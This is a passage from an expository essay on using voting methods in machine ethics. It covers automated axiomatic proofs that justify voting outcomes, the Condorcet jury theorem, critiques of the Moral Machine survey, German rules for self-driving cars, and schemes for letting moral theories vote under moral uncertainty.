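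| 5 | ABC, ABC, BCA | A, B | Adding the ballots from step 4 gives the five from step 3. Adding a complete tie can't change the winners (reinforcement). |
| 6 | ABC, CBA | A, B, C | The rankings are opposite (cancellation). |
| 7 | ABC, BCA | B | B has moved up on the second ballot from step 6 (positive responsiveness). |
| 8 | ABC three times, BCA twice | B | B is the only shared winner of steps 5 and 7 (reinforcement). |

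The staff of Pantry A could reply with a much shorter proof. The Condorcet principle requires a Condorcet winner to be the sole winner. A beats B and C each by three votes to two, so A should get the food.

Both proofs are valid, but they reach different winners because they use different axioms, so the two pantries now have to argue about the axioms. The next section discusses whether such principles morally bind anyone.

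The choice of axioms also lets designers rationalise a decision to some extent. In one use that Boixel and Endriss suggest, a committee oversees the election of a society's president by a fixed voting rule, then publishes a justification that may rest on other, more convincing axioms. The justification can be a correct proof without giving the actual reason the candidate won. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) formally defines transparency and deception in explaining decisions. A designer can avoid suspicion of rationalising by announcing the axioms before anyone votes. Peters and colleagues describe their explanations as showing users that the system made its decision as promised.

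In very small elections, choosing the axioms gives less control over who wins. With three voters and three options, there are 216 possible profiles, and 204 of them have a Condorcet winner. Boixel and Endriss tested seven axioms and could not justify any outcome other than the Condorcet winner in those 204 profiles. Even without the Condorcet principle, they could justify the Condorcet winner in 168 of them. The other 12 profiles are Condorcet cycles, where the axioms justify only a three-way tie.

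### How a computer finds the proof

Boixel and Endriss search for proofs by contradiction. Their program creates a variable for every profile that some or all of the voters could have produced, and the variable's value is the set of winners for that profile. Each application of an axiom becomes a constraint on these values. The program then adds the assumption that the outcome being justified does not win.

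If no assignment of winners satisfies all the constraints, the program looks for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together but could be if any one were removed. Apart from the added assumption, these constraints are the steps of the proof.

With three voters and three options, the problem has 342 variables, and finding all the minimal justifications for one outcome took between 5 and 30 minutes. In *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022) made the search much faster by starting from the real profile of ballots. Their algorithm first looks for a proof using only the constraints that involve that profile alone. If it finds none, it adds constraints that link the real profile to others, then constraints that link those profiles to further ones, and searches again after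 each addition.

The algorithm also leaves out constraints that others already imply, and it turns each common pattern into a single step, such as the move from a complete tie to a single winner in steps 6 and 7 above. With these shortcuts, it processed all 762 types of profile with four voters and four options in less than 40 minutes, compared with about 22 hours without them.

The table shows the largest elections that Nardi and colleagues tried.

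| Options | Voters | Source of ballots | Profiles explained | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | Random | 180 of 180 | 0.9 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 3 | 12 | Real elections | 180 of 180 | 1.2 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 4 | 8 | Random | 167 of 180 | 2.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | Real elections | 161 of 180 | 1 minute | 8.2 minutes |

Across all the tests with four options, the algorithm explained 74% of profiles. It stopped after three rounds of expansion, so some of the unexplained profiles may have longer proofs. One extra option makes such a difference because the number of possible profiles grows so quickly. Even if we ignore who cast which ballot, up to 12 voters can produce about 18,600 profiles with three options, while up to eight voters can produce over ten million with four. The algorithm's performance is good enough for a hiring committee with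 a shortlist, but not for a dispatcher with hundreds of pantries.

### How long the proof has to be

A designer who has already chosen the Borda rule doesn't need this search. Peters and colleagues show how to construct a proof of any Borda result directly, in a number of steps that grows with *m*², where *m* is the number of options. The number of voters hardly affects the proof's length. Their proof for the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which had more than 3,000 voters, is barely longer than the one for an example with eight voters and four options.

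The construction works because the Borda winner depends only on the margin of each head-to-head contest. With *m* options there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 contests, and any set of margins can be built, up to a common multiple, from about that many simple elections with obvious winners, like those in steps 1 and 2 above. These elections can be combined into one large election by reinforcement, and by cancellation the real ballots must have the same winner.

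With these axioms, a much shorter proof is almost never possible when there are many voters. Peters and colleagues prove that if a proof uses too few of the simple elections, some other voting rule is consistent with every step but elects a different winner on the real ballots. Proofs for plurality and approval voting grow only in proportion to *m*.

The number of head-to-head contests rises from six with four options to 72,010 with the 380 recipients in the food rescue trial. Peters and colleagues call a proof of quadratic length a "nonstarter" for that system. Justifying a winner among only the twelve recipients on the dispatcher's list would reduce the number to 66, but Borda can pick a different winner from those twelve than from all 380.

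These proofs may also refer to imaginary elections with more voters than the real one. In the eight-voter example, one step copies every voter 16 times. Boixel and Endriss forbid extra voters, which they consider reasonable when the explanation is for human users, but then some Borda results have no proof. Step 5 above is an example. It justifies a tie between A and B on three ballots only by using the five ballots in step 3, which would not be allowed if the electorate had just three voters.

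### Do such explanations persuade people?

Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, tested explanations of ranked votes on over 600 people. A program generated some explanations from desirable properties of voting rules. Others came from crowdsourcing, in which people write arguments and the researchers select the most convincing. Explanations helped when the winner was the participant's least favourite candidate.

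A catalogue entry for the experiment by Suryanarayana and colleagues lists 465 participants and four invented elections, each with three candidates and 29 voters. Because the elections were invented, the participants had much less at stake than a pantry that loses a delivery. Greater satisfaction also doesn't show that the participants understood the argument, and a misleading explanation might have had the same effect.

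The study also does not settle whether people would accept a chain of eight steps. Endriss (2022), in *Automated justification of collective decisions*, announced an online demonstration that generates such chains for small elections and asks visitors to rate them. Nardi and colleagues still list as future work a user study of which justifications people understand and accept. One possible improvement is a method that Endriss (2024) describes in *Explainability in Social Choice*. It keeps a list of possible outcomes and narrows it with each axiom until one is left. Endriss considers the result reasonably close to an explanation in ordinary language.

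### Proofs from predicted ballots

In virtual democracy, a proof shows that the outcome follows from the predicted ballots, but it can't show that the predictions are right. In the earlier election with 550 and 450 voters, prediction errors made B the Condorcet winner instead of A. The Condorcet principle then gives a one-step proof that B should win, even though applying it to the true ballots proves that A should win.

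A proof also doesn't show how easily an error could change the result. If the models predict 90% of pairs correctly, the five ballots in the delivery to Pantry B contain 1.5 wrongly ordered pairs on average. Correcting just one pair could change the result, since A and B tie under Borda if one minority voter really ranks the recipients B, A, C. A contrastive explanation would show this sensitivity, so it is worth giving alongside the proof.

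Peters and colleagues accept that a system of this kind must explain each voter's model as well as how it combined the votes. On a panel of two dozen people, members can inspect and correct their own predicted ballots. The Moral Machine system has no individual ballots when it decides, so voters cannot check theirs. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that many voting rules would agree with the system's choice. This is also a justification from axioms, but it starts from the averaged weights rather than the voters' own rankings.

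### When a neural network counts the votes

The proofs for Borda also rely on knowing which axioms the voting rule satisfies. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) tested whether neural networks satisfy the axioms of the rules they learn to imitate. They trained three kinds of network on the results of plurality, Borda and Copeland in simulated elections with up to 77 voters and seven options.

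The networks were accurate but often violated neutrality, which all three rules satisfy. One network trained on plurality gave the right winners 95.4% of the time but satisfied neutrality in only 80.5% of elections. In the other 19.5%, renaming the options changed which one won. Some gap is expected because the neutrality test is stricter than the accuracy test, requiring consistent results across 50 renamings of each election. Violating neutrality is still a serious fault in a system that chooses between pantries, because the order in which the database lists them could determine who gets the food.

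Hornischer and Terzopoulou found that adding copies of the training elections with the options renamed didn't reliably improve neutrality more than adding the same number of new elections. They then trained networks to satisfy the axioms directly instead of imitating existing rules. The table shows how often each rule satisfied each axiom, as a percentage of the simulated elections where the axiom applied. The average also includes anonymity and the Pareto principle, which all five rules always satisfied.

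| Rule | Neutrality | Condorcet principle | Independence | Average of five axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 100 | 95.5 | 37.2 | 86.5 |
| Copeland | 100 | 100 | 28.0 | 85.6 |
| Stable Voting, a recent rule based on head-to-head margins | 100 | 100 | 43.0 | 88.6 |
| Best network, before averaging | 72.5 | 94.2 | 41.8 | 81.7 |
| Best network, after averaging | 100 | 96.8 | 41.2 | 87.6 |

Averaging runs the network on every possible renaming of the options and combines the answers, which makes the network neutral by design. The network is also anonymous by design because it averages the ballots before processing them. It learned neither property from examples, which suggests that designers should build in such symmetries wherever they can.

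The averaged network is about as good as the best known rules by this measure, and it disagrees with each of them in roughly 9% or more of elections. This makes it interesting as a new voting rule but harder to justify to someone who lost. If a Condorcet winner loses, the fact that the network elects the Condorcet winner 96.8% of the time doesn't explain why. A designer could search for a proof of that result, but might not find one, and the search is too slow for large elections. Borda is easy to compute exactly and has a method for constructing proofs, so a designer who has to explain decisions has little reason to replace it with a network.

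## Whether a vote can make a decision right

The staff of Pantry A could check every step of the proof for Pantry B and still ask why a vote should decide where the food goes. Defenders of voting have two main answers. One is that a majority is likely to be right, and the other is that a fair vote binds the people who lose it, even if the majority is wrong.

### The jury theorem

The 1785 essay in which Condorcet described voting cycles also contains the best-known argument that majorities tend to be right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently picks the correct one with probability *p*. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if *p* is above ½, the majority in a group of three or more voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a single voter. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% if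 *p* is above ½ and zero if *p* is below ½.

If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, the expected number of correct votes is 60.6. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer votes are correct. The standard deviation is about five votes, so this will rarely happen. The table shows how often the majority is right for different values of *p*.

| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
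|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 74% | under 0.1% |

In a very large electorate, a small difference in voters' accuracy can decide whether the majority is almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong. With 1.3 million voters, as in the Moral Machine data, the majority is right about 99% of the time if each voter has a 50.1% chance of being right, but only about 1% of the time if that chance is 49.9%.

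### Applying the theorem to moral questions

The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. A defendant either committed the crime or did not, but philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers in this sense. People who think moral questions lack such answers cannot use the theorem to defend voting on them.

A weaker standard would call an answer correct if people would accept it after thinking the matter through. Baum discusses a proposal of this kind, coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligent AI works out what people would want if they were as smart as it is. He doubts that more reflection always improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully to the conclusion that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks the common-sense view Benatar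 presumably started from was better.

Even if moral questions have correct answers, it is hard to know whether voters choose them more than half the time. New evidence sometimes shows that a jury convicted the wrong person, but no comparable evidence can settle a moral dispute. The vote count can't show how reliable voters are either. If 70% choose A over B, then 70% of voters were right if A is correct, but only 30% were right if B is. Anyone who treats the majority as evidence for A must already believe that people tend to be right about such questions.

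The assumption that voters err independently is also doubtful. Suppose that in four out of five dilemmas each voter has a 70% chance of being right, but in the fifth a common prejudice lowers this to 20%. Each voter is then right 60% of the time on average. A majority of 101 voters is almost always right about the first four dilemmas and almost always wrong about the fifth, so it is right about 80% of the time, instead of the 98% it would reach if the voters erred independently. Adding voters cannot raise its accuracy above 80%.

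The problem is even worse if voters copy their views from a few sources. Suppose each of the 101 voters takes their moral opinions from one of three newspapers, and no newspaper is read by more than half of the voters. If each newspaper is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time, no more often than a majority of just three independent voters with the same accuracy.

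The Moral Machine's regional differences suggest that shared influences affect people's judgments in practice. If every visitor aimed at the same answer and made independent errors of the same kind, the averages for large countries would be nearly identical. Upbringing and culture may bring some people closer to the truth and others further from it, but they make errors within a country more alike.

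Discussion before the vote can correct individual mistakes or spread them. Baum points out that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, while much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone.

The theorem's premises are more plausible for factual questions that bear on a moral decision, such as whether a pantry can hand out 200 loaves before they go stale. But the food rescue and kidney surveys mostly asked people what should take priority, and the theorem applies to such questions only if they have correct answers.

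### Accepting a result you think is wrong

The procedural argument for voting starts from the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, which Baum illustrates with the American slogan "no taxation without representation". The argument doesn't require moral facts. On this view, designers who program their own morality into a system treat everyone else unfairly, even if their morality is correct. Baum quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

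Suppose a volunteer thinks Pantry A should get the food, but the panel votes for Pantry B. She can still think A deserves it and have a reason to take the food to B, because the panel had to decide somehow, and ignoring the vote would give her judgement more weight than everyone else's.

Tossing a coin would also have given everyone equal weight, so equality alone cannot be the reason for holding a vote. Unlike a coin toss, a vote depends on what people think, so the quality of the process matters. A person has more reason to accept a loss if she knew she was voting, could argue with the other voters beforehand, and can help change the system later. The food rescue panel came fairly close to this. Its members knew that their models would vote, chose which model would represent them, and had a say in how much weight each group got.

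The Moral Machine was much further from it. Noothigattu and colleagues write that the website was originally meant to study how people make ethical decisions, and that they later realised its data could also be used to automate them. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, describe the project as a starting point for public discussion. Visitors were therefore answering a survey, and researchers later turned their answers into votes. This makes it hard to tell a pedestrian who disagrees with the result that she lost a fair election.

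### Who gets a say

Baum argues that designers must decide whose ethical views count, how to measure them and how to combine them before any vote. He calls the first choice "standing". Someone has standing if the system takes their ethical views into account.

Baum's main example is the speed of a self-driving car. Driving fast saves the passengers time, while driving slowly saves energy and reduces pollution, which benefits almost everyone else. In one study he cites, energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. If the car learns its driving style from its passengers, only they have standing, although the pollution also affects other people.

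The Moral Machine was open to anyone with internet access. If being affected gives people a right to vote, a visitor in Brazil has little claim to decide how a car in Munich should crash, while people who walk the streets of Munich have a strong claim. Most of them never visited the website. A carmaker that wanted procedural legitimacy would need to consult the people who will share the road with its cars.

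Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and that democracies exclude children from voting because they may lack the capacity to make such judgements. He thinks excluding them from an AI's electorate may not matter much if their parents have standing, since parents care a great deal about their children's interests.

People who don't exist yet are at greater risk. Psychologists typically find that people value future generations less than the present one, so an AI that follows the present generation's preferences may use up resources that later ones need. Earth could remain habitable for a few billion years, so future people could vastly outnumber those alive today.

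For animals, the choice of electorate may almost settle the outcome. Robots already manage livestock on some farms. Baum writes that a farm robot that learns its values only from people could continue the treatment animals receive in factory farms or make it worse. If it also counts the animals' preferences, it may find ways to treat them better, or even conclude that it should free them. Human voters can take the animals' side, but the animals then depend on those voters' goodwill, as women did when only men could vote on women's suffrage.

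If AI systems had standing, anyone who can copy an AI could create as many voters as they like, and counting every copy could let the AIs outvote all humans. But excluding AIs just because they would win seems arbitrary if they have the capacities that give people standing. Baum compares such an exclusion to the white minority's disenfranchisement of the black majority in apartheid South Africa.

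Most of these groups, apart from children, cannot answer a questionnaire. Someone has to speak for future people or for pigs, as staff at the recipient organisations spoke for the people who eat the donated food. The designers must choose these representatives and decide how many votes each gets, and those decisions can determine the result.

### Which of a person's views to count

Baum argues that even one person may not have a single view to measure. He cites a review of 41 studies that estimated how much less people value gains and losses when they come later. The estimated discount rates ranged from −6%, which means the future matters more than the present, to infinity, which means the future doesn't matter at all. Some of the variation came from what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much of it seemed to come from how the studies measured discount rates.

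Suppose an environmentalist drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will also drive fast, while a car that follows her stated views on how people should drive will save energy. Both methods are easy to program, and both could arguably reflect her real view. The designer could pick the one that leads to the better result, but this requires the kind of ethical judgement that voting was supposed to avoid.

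The way a system collects answers can also give some people more votes than others. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and some of them repeatedly taught it obscenities. Baum calls this a "vote early and often" principle and thinks giving each person one vote might have worked better. But an equal vote for everyone can leave minorities unprotected. The US Senate gives each state two seats, partly to protect small states, and this gives their voters more influence per person.

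Baum concludes that these choices can matter more than whether a system uses voting. For example, a car that follows a vote and one that maximises total welfare may both drive slowly if they count future generations and fast if they don't. He accepts that voting can reduce how much designers impose their own views, but he considers this a weak justification.

It may be stronger than he suggests for a small system. A food charity can list nearly everyone its decisions affect, and a panel of those people can correct a designer who has misjudged what matters. With a farm robot, the designer decides whether animals count, and that decision may leave human voters with little to correct.

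### What people prefer and what is right

Other critics object to using people's preferences as a source of moral guidance. Futurism's *Crowdsourced Morality Could Determine the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* reports the law professor James Grimmelmann's view that an AI which learns its morality from a crowd is only as good as the crowd, so it will be prejudiced if most people in the crowd are.

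In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) criticises researchers who use such preferences as a benchmark, a dataset and measure for comparing how well systems perform a task. An image benchmark can test whether a program recognises an apple because the people who labelled the pictures know which ones show apples. Scoring a car by how often it agrees with the Moral Machine's visitors measures only how closely the car matches public opinion, and LaCroix calls it a category mistake to treat this as a measure of how ethical the car is.

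He also argues that trolley problems were never meant to be tests with correct answers. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the first one in 1967 in an article about abortion. In the versions that LaCroix discusses, most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. The outcome is the same in both cases, so philosophers look for a principle that explains why the judgements differ. Foot's explanation was that the duty not to harm people usually outweighs the duty to help them.

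According to LaCroix, such a thought experiment can at most show that if you have certain intuitions, a certain principle explains them. It cannot show that the intuitions are right. He also says that a moral dilemma has no right answer by design. This seems too strong, since a case can be deliberately difficult and still have a right answer. The benchmark fails either way, because agreement with a survey would not show that a system had found the right answer.

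An anti-realist, someone who thinks there are no moral facts, could reply that public acceptance is the closest thing to ethics that anyone can measure. LaCroix accepts this reply but considers it beside the point. He objects that researchers often measure what people accept and present it as what is ethical. He worries that when companies do most AI research, a carmaker could advertise a car as ethical because it scored well on a set of trolley problems.

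This criticism applies less to someone who defends voting as a fair procedure. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that society's view can guide a decision where nobody can specify the true principles, and they don't claim that the majority discovers the truth. If two outcomes are equally defensible, that may even be a reason to let people vote. But someone who defends voting this way has to show that the process was fair, and a high score for agreement with survey answers doesn't show that.

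The dilemmas also leave out much of what a real car must consider. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* points out that self-driving cars make a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the Moral Machine gave no information about probabilities or degrees of harm. Someone who would hit one person to avoid hitting five might answer differently if the choice were between a 90% chance of breaking one person's leg and a 5% chance of killing five.

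### The authority of a large survey

In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, Etienne calls the Moral Machine's approach "deeply incompatible with a moral investigation" and sees theories of computational social choice as a great danger to democracies. According to LaCroix, Etienne objects that the voting system relies on what is socially acceptable instead of what is fair or right, and that people's opinions about such dilemmas may change a lot over time.

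A survey can misleadingly present a company's decision as the public's. Suppose a carmaker decides that its cars should protect passengers, and a victim's family complains. The company would have to defend a decision it made itself, but if it can cite millions of survey answers, the family appears to be arguing with the public. Yet the company chose the participants, the questions and the method of counting. Voters in a democratic election can hear arguments from both sides beforehand and remove the winners at the next one, but the Moral Machine gave its participants neither opportunity.

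Lawmakers can accept this objection to treating survey answers as a final decision and still take those answers into account. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* partly rejects criticisms of the Moral Machine and argues that the experiment's findings have contributed to the debate about regulating self-driving cars. Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, also consider public opinion relevant to law and ethics. A parliament could use a survey to find out where its proposals conflict with what most people think, then debate who is right.

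### When the law forbids what the majority wants

Such a conflict arose in Germany, where the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 rules for the transport minister. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and executives from two carmakers. The ninth rule strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in unavoidable accidents.

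A car that followed the preferences of the Moral Machine's visitors would break this rule, for example by favouring the young. The visitors and the commission agree on other matters. The commission requires cars to sacrifice animals or property to prevent injuries to people, and it says programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". But the same rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, so it leaves unclear whether a car may swerve to kill one person instead of five.

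One reason to treat numbers differently from personal features is that nobody knows before an accident whether they will be one of the five or the one. If all six people are equally likely to be in any position, a rule that saves the larger group gives each of them a five in six chance of survival, compared with one in six under the opposite rule. But a rule that spares women lowers their risk by raising the risk for men, and men know this in advance.

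Age is harder to classify. A defender of the majority could say that a rule that spares the young treats people alike over a lifetime, because everyone who is old was once young. This argument doesn't hold for people who are already old when the rule takes effect, since it puts them at a disadvantage and never protected them when they were young. But it still makes a preference for the young easier to defend than a preference for the rich, and a reasonable legislature might disagree with the commission about age.

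Germany's elected parliament included the ban on weighing victims' personal characteristics in the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, but left out the commission's general ban on offsetting victims. Kirchmair notes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the European Union followed with its own regulation in August 2022. One therefore can't dismiss the ban by objecting that 14 appointed experts shouldn't overrule millions of people. The online survey conflicts with a democratically enacted law, which has the better claim to represent Germans' considered decision.

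The procedural argument itself supports limits of this kind. According to the argument, people should accept a result they disagree with because the vote treated them as equals. If the majority votes to count some people's lives for less, those people no longer have that reason to accept the result. Individual rights are one way to rule out such results in advance. They apply even when the majority opposes them in a particular case, although people still have to decide which rights there are, usually through a constitution, a legislature or the courts.

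### Putting the law before the vote

Noothigattu and colleagues agree that the law comes first, and their car uses the vote only when the law doesn't determine what to do. They question whether gender and profession should affect who lives or dies, and they call adding ethical and legal principles the most important extension of their work. They see the vote as a fallback for cases the principles don't cover, which lets designers add principles gradually.

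Designers can enforce some laws by removing illegal options before the vote, such as driving onto a crowded pavement to avoid a damaged bumper. This does not work for the German ban on choosing by personal features, because the ban rules out a reason for choosing rather than an option. If a car must hit either a girl or an elderly woman, neither option is illegal in itself, so both remain in the vote. Suppose the average weights in the summary model are −0.6 for a girl and −0.4 for an elderly woman. The vote would then send the car towards the elderly woman because of her age, which the law forbids.

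To obey the ban, the designers have to change the model. They could replace the separate counts of girls, elderly women, executives and so on with a single count of people. In this example, the two options would then tie unless they differed in another permitted feature. If they tied, the car could stay in its lane or choose at random. The vote could still determine how much the number of victims matters, or whether to protect pedestrians before passengers, as long as the law leaves those questions open.

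The researchers describe the system as a proof of concept, and Futurism quotes Procaccia as saying, "We are not saying that the system is ready for deployment". He acknowledges the limitations that critics point out but argues that democracy works overall, even though people sometimes make decisions he disagrees with. The prototype shows that a computer can turn millions of answers into quick decisions. It cannot establish whether anyone has to accept those decisions, because that depends on who voted, what they knew and which rights the system respects.

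Once the designers have excluded every option that would violate someone's rights, the remaining options may all be acceptable, and the case for letting a vote decide between them is stronger. Neither Pantry A nor Pantry B has a right to tonight's bread, and sending it to either would be decent. If the people involved have agreed to settle such cases by a fair vote and B wins, their agreement gives the dispatcher a new reason to choose B. In this limited sense, a vote can make a decision right, but it could not make it right to let an old man die because he was old.

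## Letting moral theories vote instead of people

A system that must make moral decisions could let moral theories vote instead of the public. Utilitarianism, for example, judges acts by how much well-being they produce, while deontology judges them by rules such as "don't kill". Nobody knows which theory is right, so the designer gives each one a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. The credences add up to 1, and each theory's share of the votes equals its credence.

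A theory can rank options that no survey asked about, so the system doesn't have to predict people's answers. Some theories also give weight to animals and future people, who can't answer surveys.

### A judge with three theories

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed in 2016 that someone who is unsure which theory is right should count the theories' votes with the Borda rule. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a judge who is confident that a man accused of murder is innocent. If she acquits him, the crowd outside will riot and several people will die. If she orders a retrial, a later court will acquit him, with a much smaller risk of a riot. She gives some credence to three theories:

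| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | convict, retrial, acquit |
| A form of common-sense morality | 34% | retrial, acquit, convict |
| A deontological theory | 31% | acquit, retrial, convict |

If the judge follows the theory she finds most credible, she convicts an innocent man. With a weighted Borda count, she instead multiplies the points each theory gives an option by her credence in that theory, then adds up the results. Convicting gets 35×2 = 70, a retrial gets 35 + 34×2 + 31 = 134, and acquitting gets 34 + 31×2 = 96, so she orders a retrial. This seems more sensible because she has 65% credence in theories that rank conviction last, and every theory ranks a retrial first or second.

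The retrial is also the Condorcet winner, so Copeland would elect it too. MacAskill and colleagues reject rules that always elect a Condorcet winner because, under these rules, raising the credence in a theory can change the winner to an option that theory ranks lower. In one of their examples, a military commander has four options and five theories, and one theory ranks the options C, D, B, A. When her credence in that theory is 1/16, minimax elects D. She then hears new arguments for the theory and raises her credence in it to 1/4, keeping her credences in the others in proportion. Minimax now elects B, which that theory ranks below D. Under Borda, the same change moves the win from A to D, which that theory ranks higher.

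One of Borda's usual weaknesses also disappears. Human voters can gain by misreporting their rankings, but the judge knows what each theory implies.

Borda's result still depends on how the designer divides up the options. Suppose someone can do nothing about a runaway trolley, flick a switch to divert it, or push a large man in front of it. With the credences in another of the book's examples, flicking the switch wins. But if the switch can move left or right with the same effect, and each direction counts as a separate option, doing nothing wins. Voting theorists call such near-copies clones. MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size and dividing the switch option's size between its two versions, which restores the original result. This works when the designer can recognise the copies, but someone has to decide each option's size.

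### Adding up scores instead

Borda uses only the order in which each theory ranks the options. If the theories also specify how much better one option is than another, an obvious alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is a theory's score for an option, and an option's expected choiceworthiness is

*C*₁*W*₁ + *C*₂*W*₂ + … ,

where *C* is each theory's credence and *W* its score for that option. Expected utility theory handles uncertainty about facts in the same way.

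The moral theories' scores must be in the same units. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) uses a trolley problem in which utilitarianism counts everyone the trolley hits, while deontology counts only those it hits because of what the agent did. Suppose five people are on the main track and one is on the side track.

| | Credence | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
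|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40% | −1 | −5 |
| Deontology | 60% | −1 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −1 | −2 |

Diverting the trolley wins. But multiplying all of deontology's scores by ten, which leaves its preferences unchanged, gives diverting a score of −6.4, so doing nothing wins. The decision depends on how the theories' scores are scaled relative to each other, and it is hard to see what could make one scaling correct.

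Even with an agreed rate, a theory with very little credence can decide the outcome if it assigns extreme scores. Suppose the designer gives 1% credence to a theory on which diverting the trolley scores −1,000 and doing nothing scores 0. That theory alone takes 10 points off diverting, more than its one-point lead. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A defender can reply that people rightly take precautions against a 1% chance of disaster, and should also take seriously a 1% chance of doing something terribly wrong. MacAskill and colleagues recommend expected choiceworthiness for theories that share a scale, and Borda for theories that only rank options.

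Some theories fall between these cases because they score options, but on scales that nobody can compare. For these, the book recommends variance voting, which subtracts a theory's average score from each option's score and divides by the standard deviation, so that every theory's scores have the same spread. Suppose two theories have 50% credence each. One scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the other scores them at 0, 90 and 100. Averaging the raw scores favours C over B by 50 to 49.5, because the second theory uses bigger numbers. Borda gives a three-way tie, because the two theories rank the options in opposite orders. Variance voting elects B, which both theories score close to their best option.

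### Training agents on trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman tested voting schemes with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get a high score. Their agent moves around a small grid while a trolley advances one square at a time. The agent can divert the trolley by standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork. The number of people on the main track, *X*, varies from 1 to 10.

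The first scheme is Nash voting. A separate neural network represents each theory and learns to vote in the way that gets the highest total score by that theory's standards. At every step, it casts a vote of any size for or against each available action. The system multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Each theory has the same voting budget for a whole episode, and larger votes use up more of it. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, in which no theory could get a higher score by changing only its own votes.

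If a vote costs its size squared, giving each theory a budget in proportion to its credence can let the result depend on how the theories are divided. A theory with 60% credence could buy a vote of √0.6, about 0.77, and one with 40% could buy a vote of about 0.63. If a philosopher split the second theory into two versions with 20% each, the two could buy 0.89 between them and win, although nothing about the case had changed.

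The second scheme adapts variance voting to a series of decisions. Each theory's vote for an action is its estimate of the total score that will follow, rescaled by how much these estimates typically vary across the situations the agent meets.

| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| One person on the side track, *X* on the main track | The theory with more credence wins, whatever *X* is | Diverts more readily as *X* rises |
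| Two people on the side track, and the agent can also push a large man in front of the trolley | Pushes the man or does nothing | Diverts the trolley as a compromise when credences are similar |
| One person on the side track, plus a "doomsday" action that both theories rank last | The extra action makes no difference | The extra action makes the agent do nothing more often |

The first row shows what Ecoffet and Lehman call stakes insensitivity. If there is only one decision to make, a theory gains nothing by saving votes, so it uses its whole budget whether one extra person is at risk or nine. When the researchers put two trolley problems in each episode and hid the second *X* until the first was over, the networks saved some votes if the first problem had low stakes. A system that makes many decisions might therefore be less prone to this flaw.

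In the second test, utilitarianism scores pushing the man at −1, diverting at −2 and doing nothing at −*X*, while deontology scores them at −4, −1 and 0. When *X* is large, diverting is nearly the best option for both theories. But a network voting for a theory with 51% of the credence can outvote the other completely, so it has no reason to accept its second choice. Nash voting did sometimes reach the compromise when the networks were trained without information about which theory they were up against, which suggests that tactical voting partly explains the failure to compromise. The judge avoided tactical voting by counting the theories' true rankings, but the problem returns when networks learn to vote on the theories' behalf.

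Variance voting instead violates Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, because adding the doomsday action can change the agent's decision even though neither theory would ever recommend it. Doomsday scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology, so it greatly increases the spread of utilitarianism's scores, and the rescaling then shrinks the difference between hitting one person and hitting ten. In a simplified calculation, suppose the agent makes a single choice and *X* is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10. The agent then diverts the trolley away from ten people if utilitarianism has at least 37% credence without the doomsday action, or at least 78% with it. A designer could delete an action that every theory ranks last, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend this fix to more complicated cases.

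They also considered picking a theory at random, with each theory's probability equal to its credence. This gives each theory influence in proportion to its credence, but under a theory with 0.1% credence, the best option might be to shut down the internet forever. A system that draws a new theory for each decision has a 63% chance of drawing that theory at least once in 1,000 decisions.

These are early results from toy problems. The researchers trained each variant only once, and Nash voting was often unstable. They also wrote the theories' scores by hand, which would be much harder to do for a robot on a real street. Still, the experiments show that each scheme can fail even on a small, simple grid.

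### Problems over a series of decisions

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. They favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

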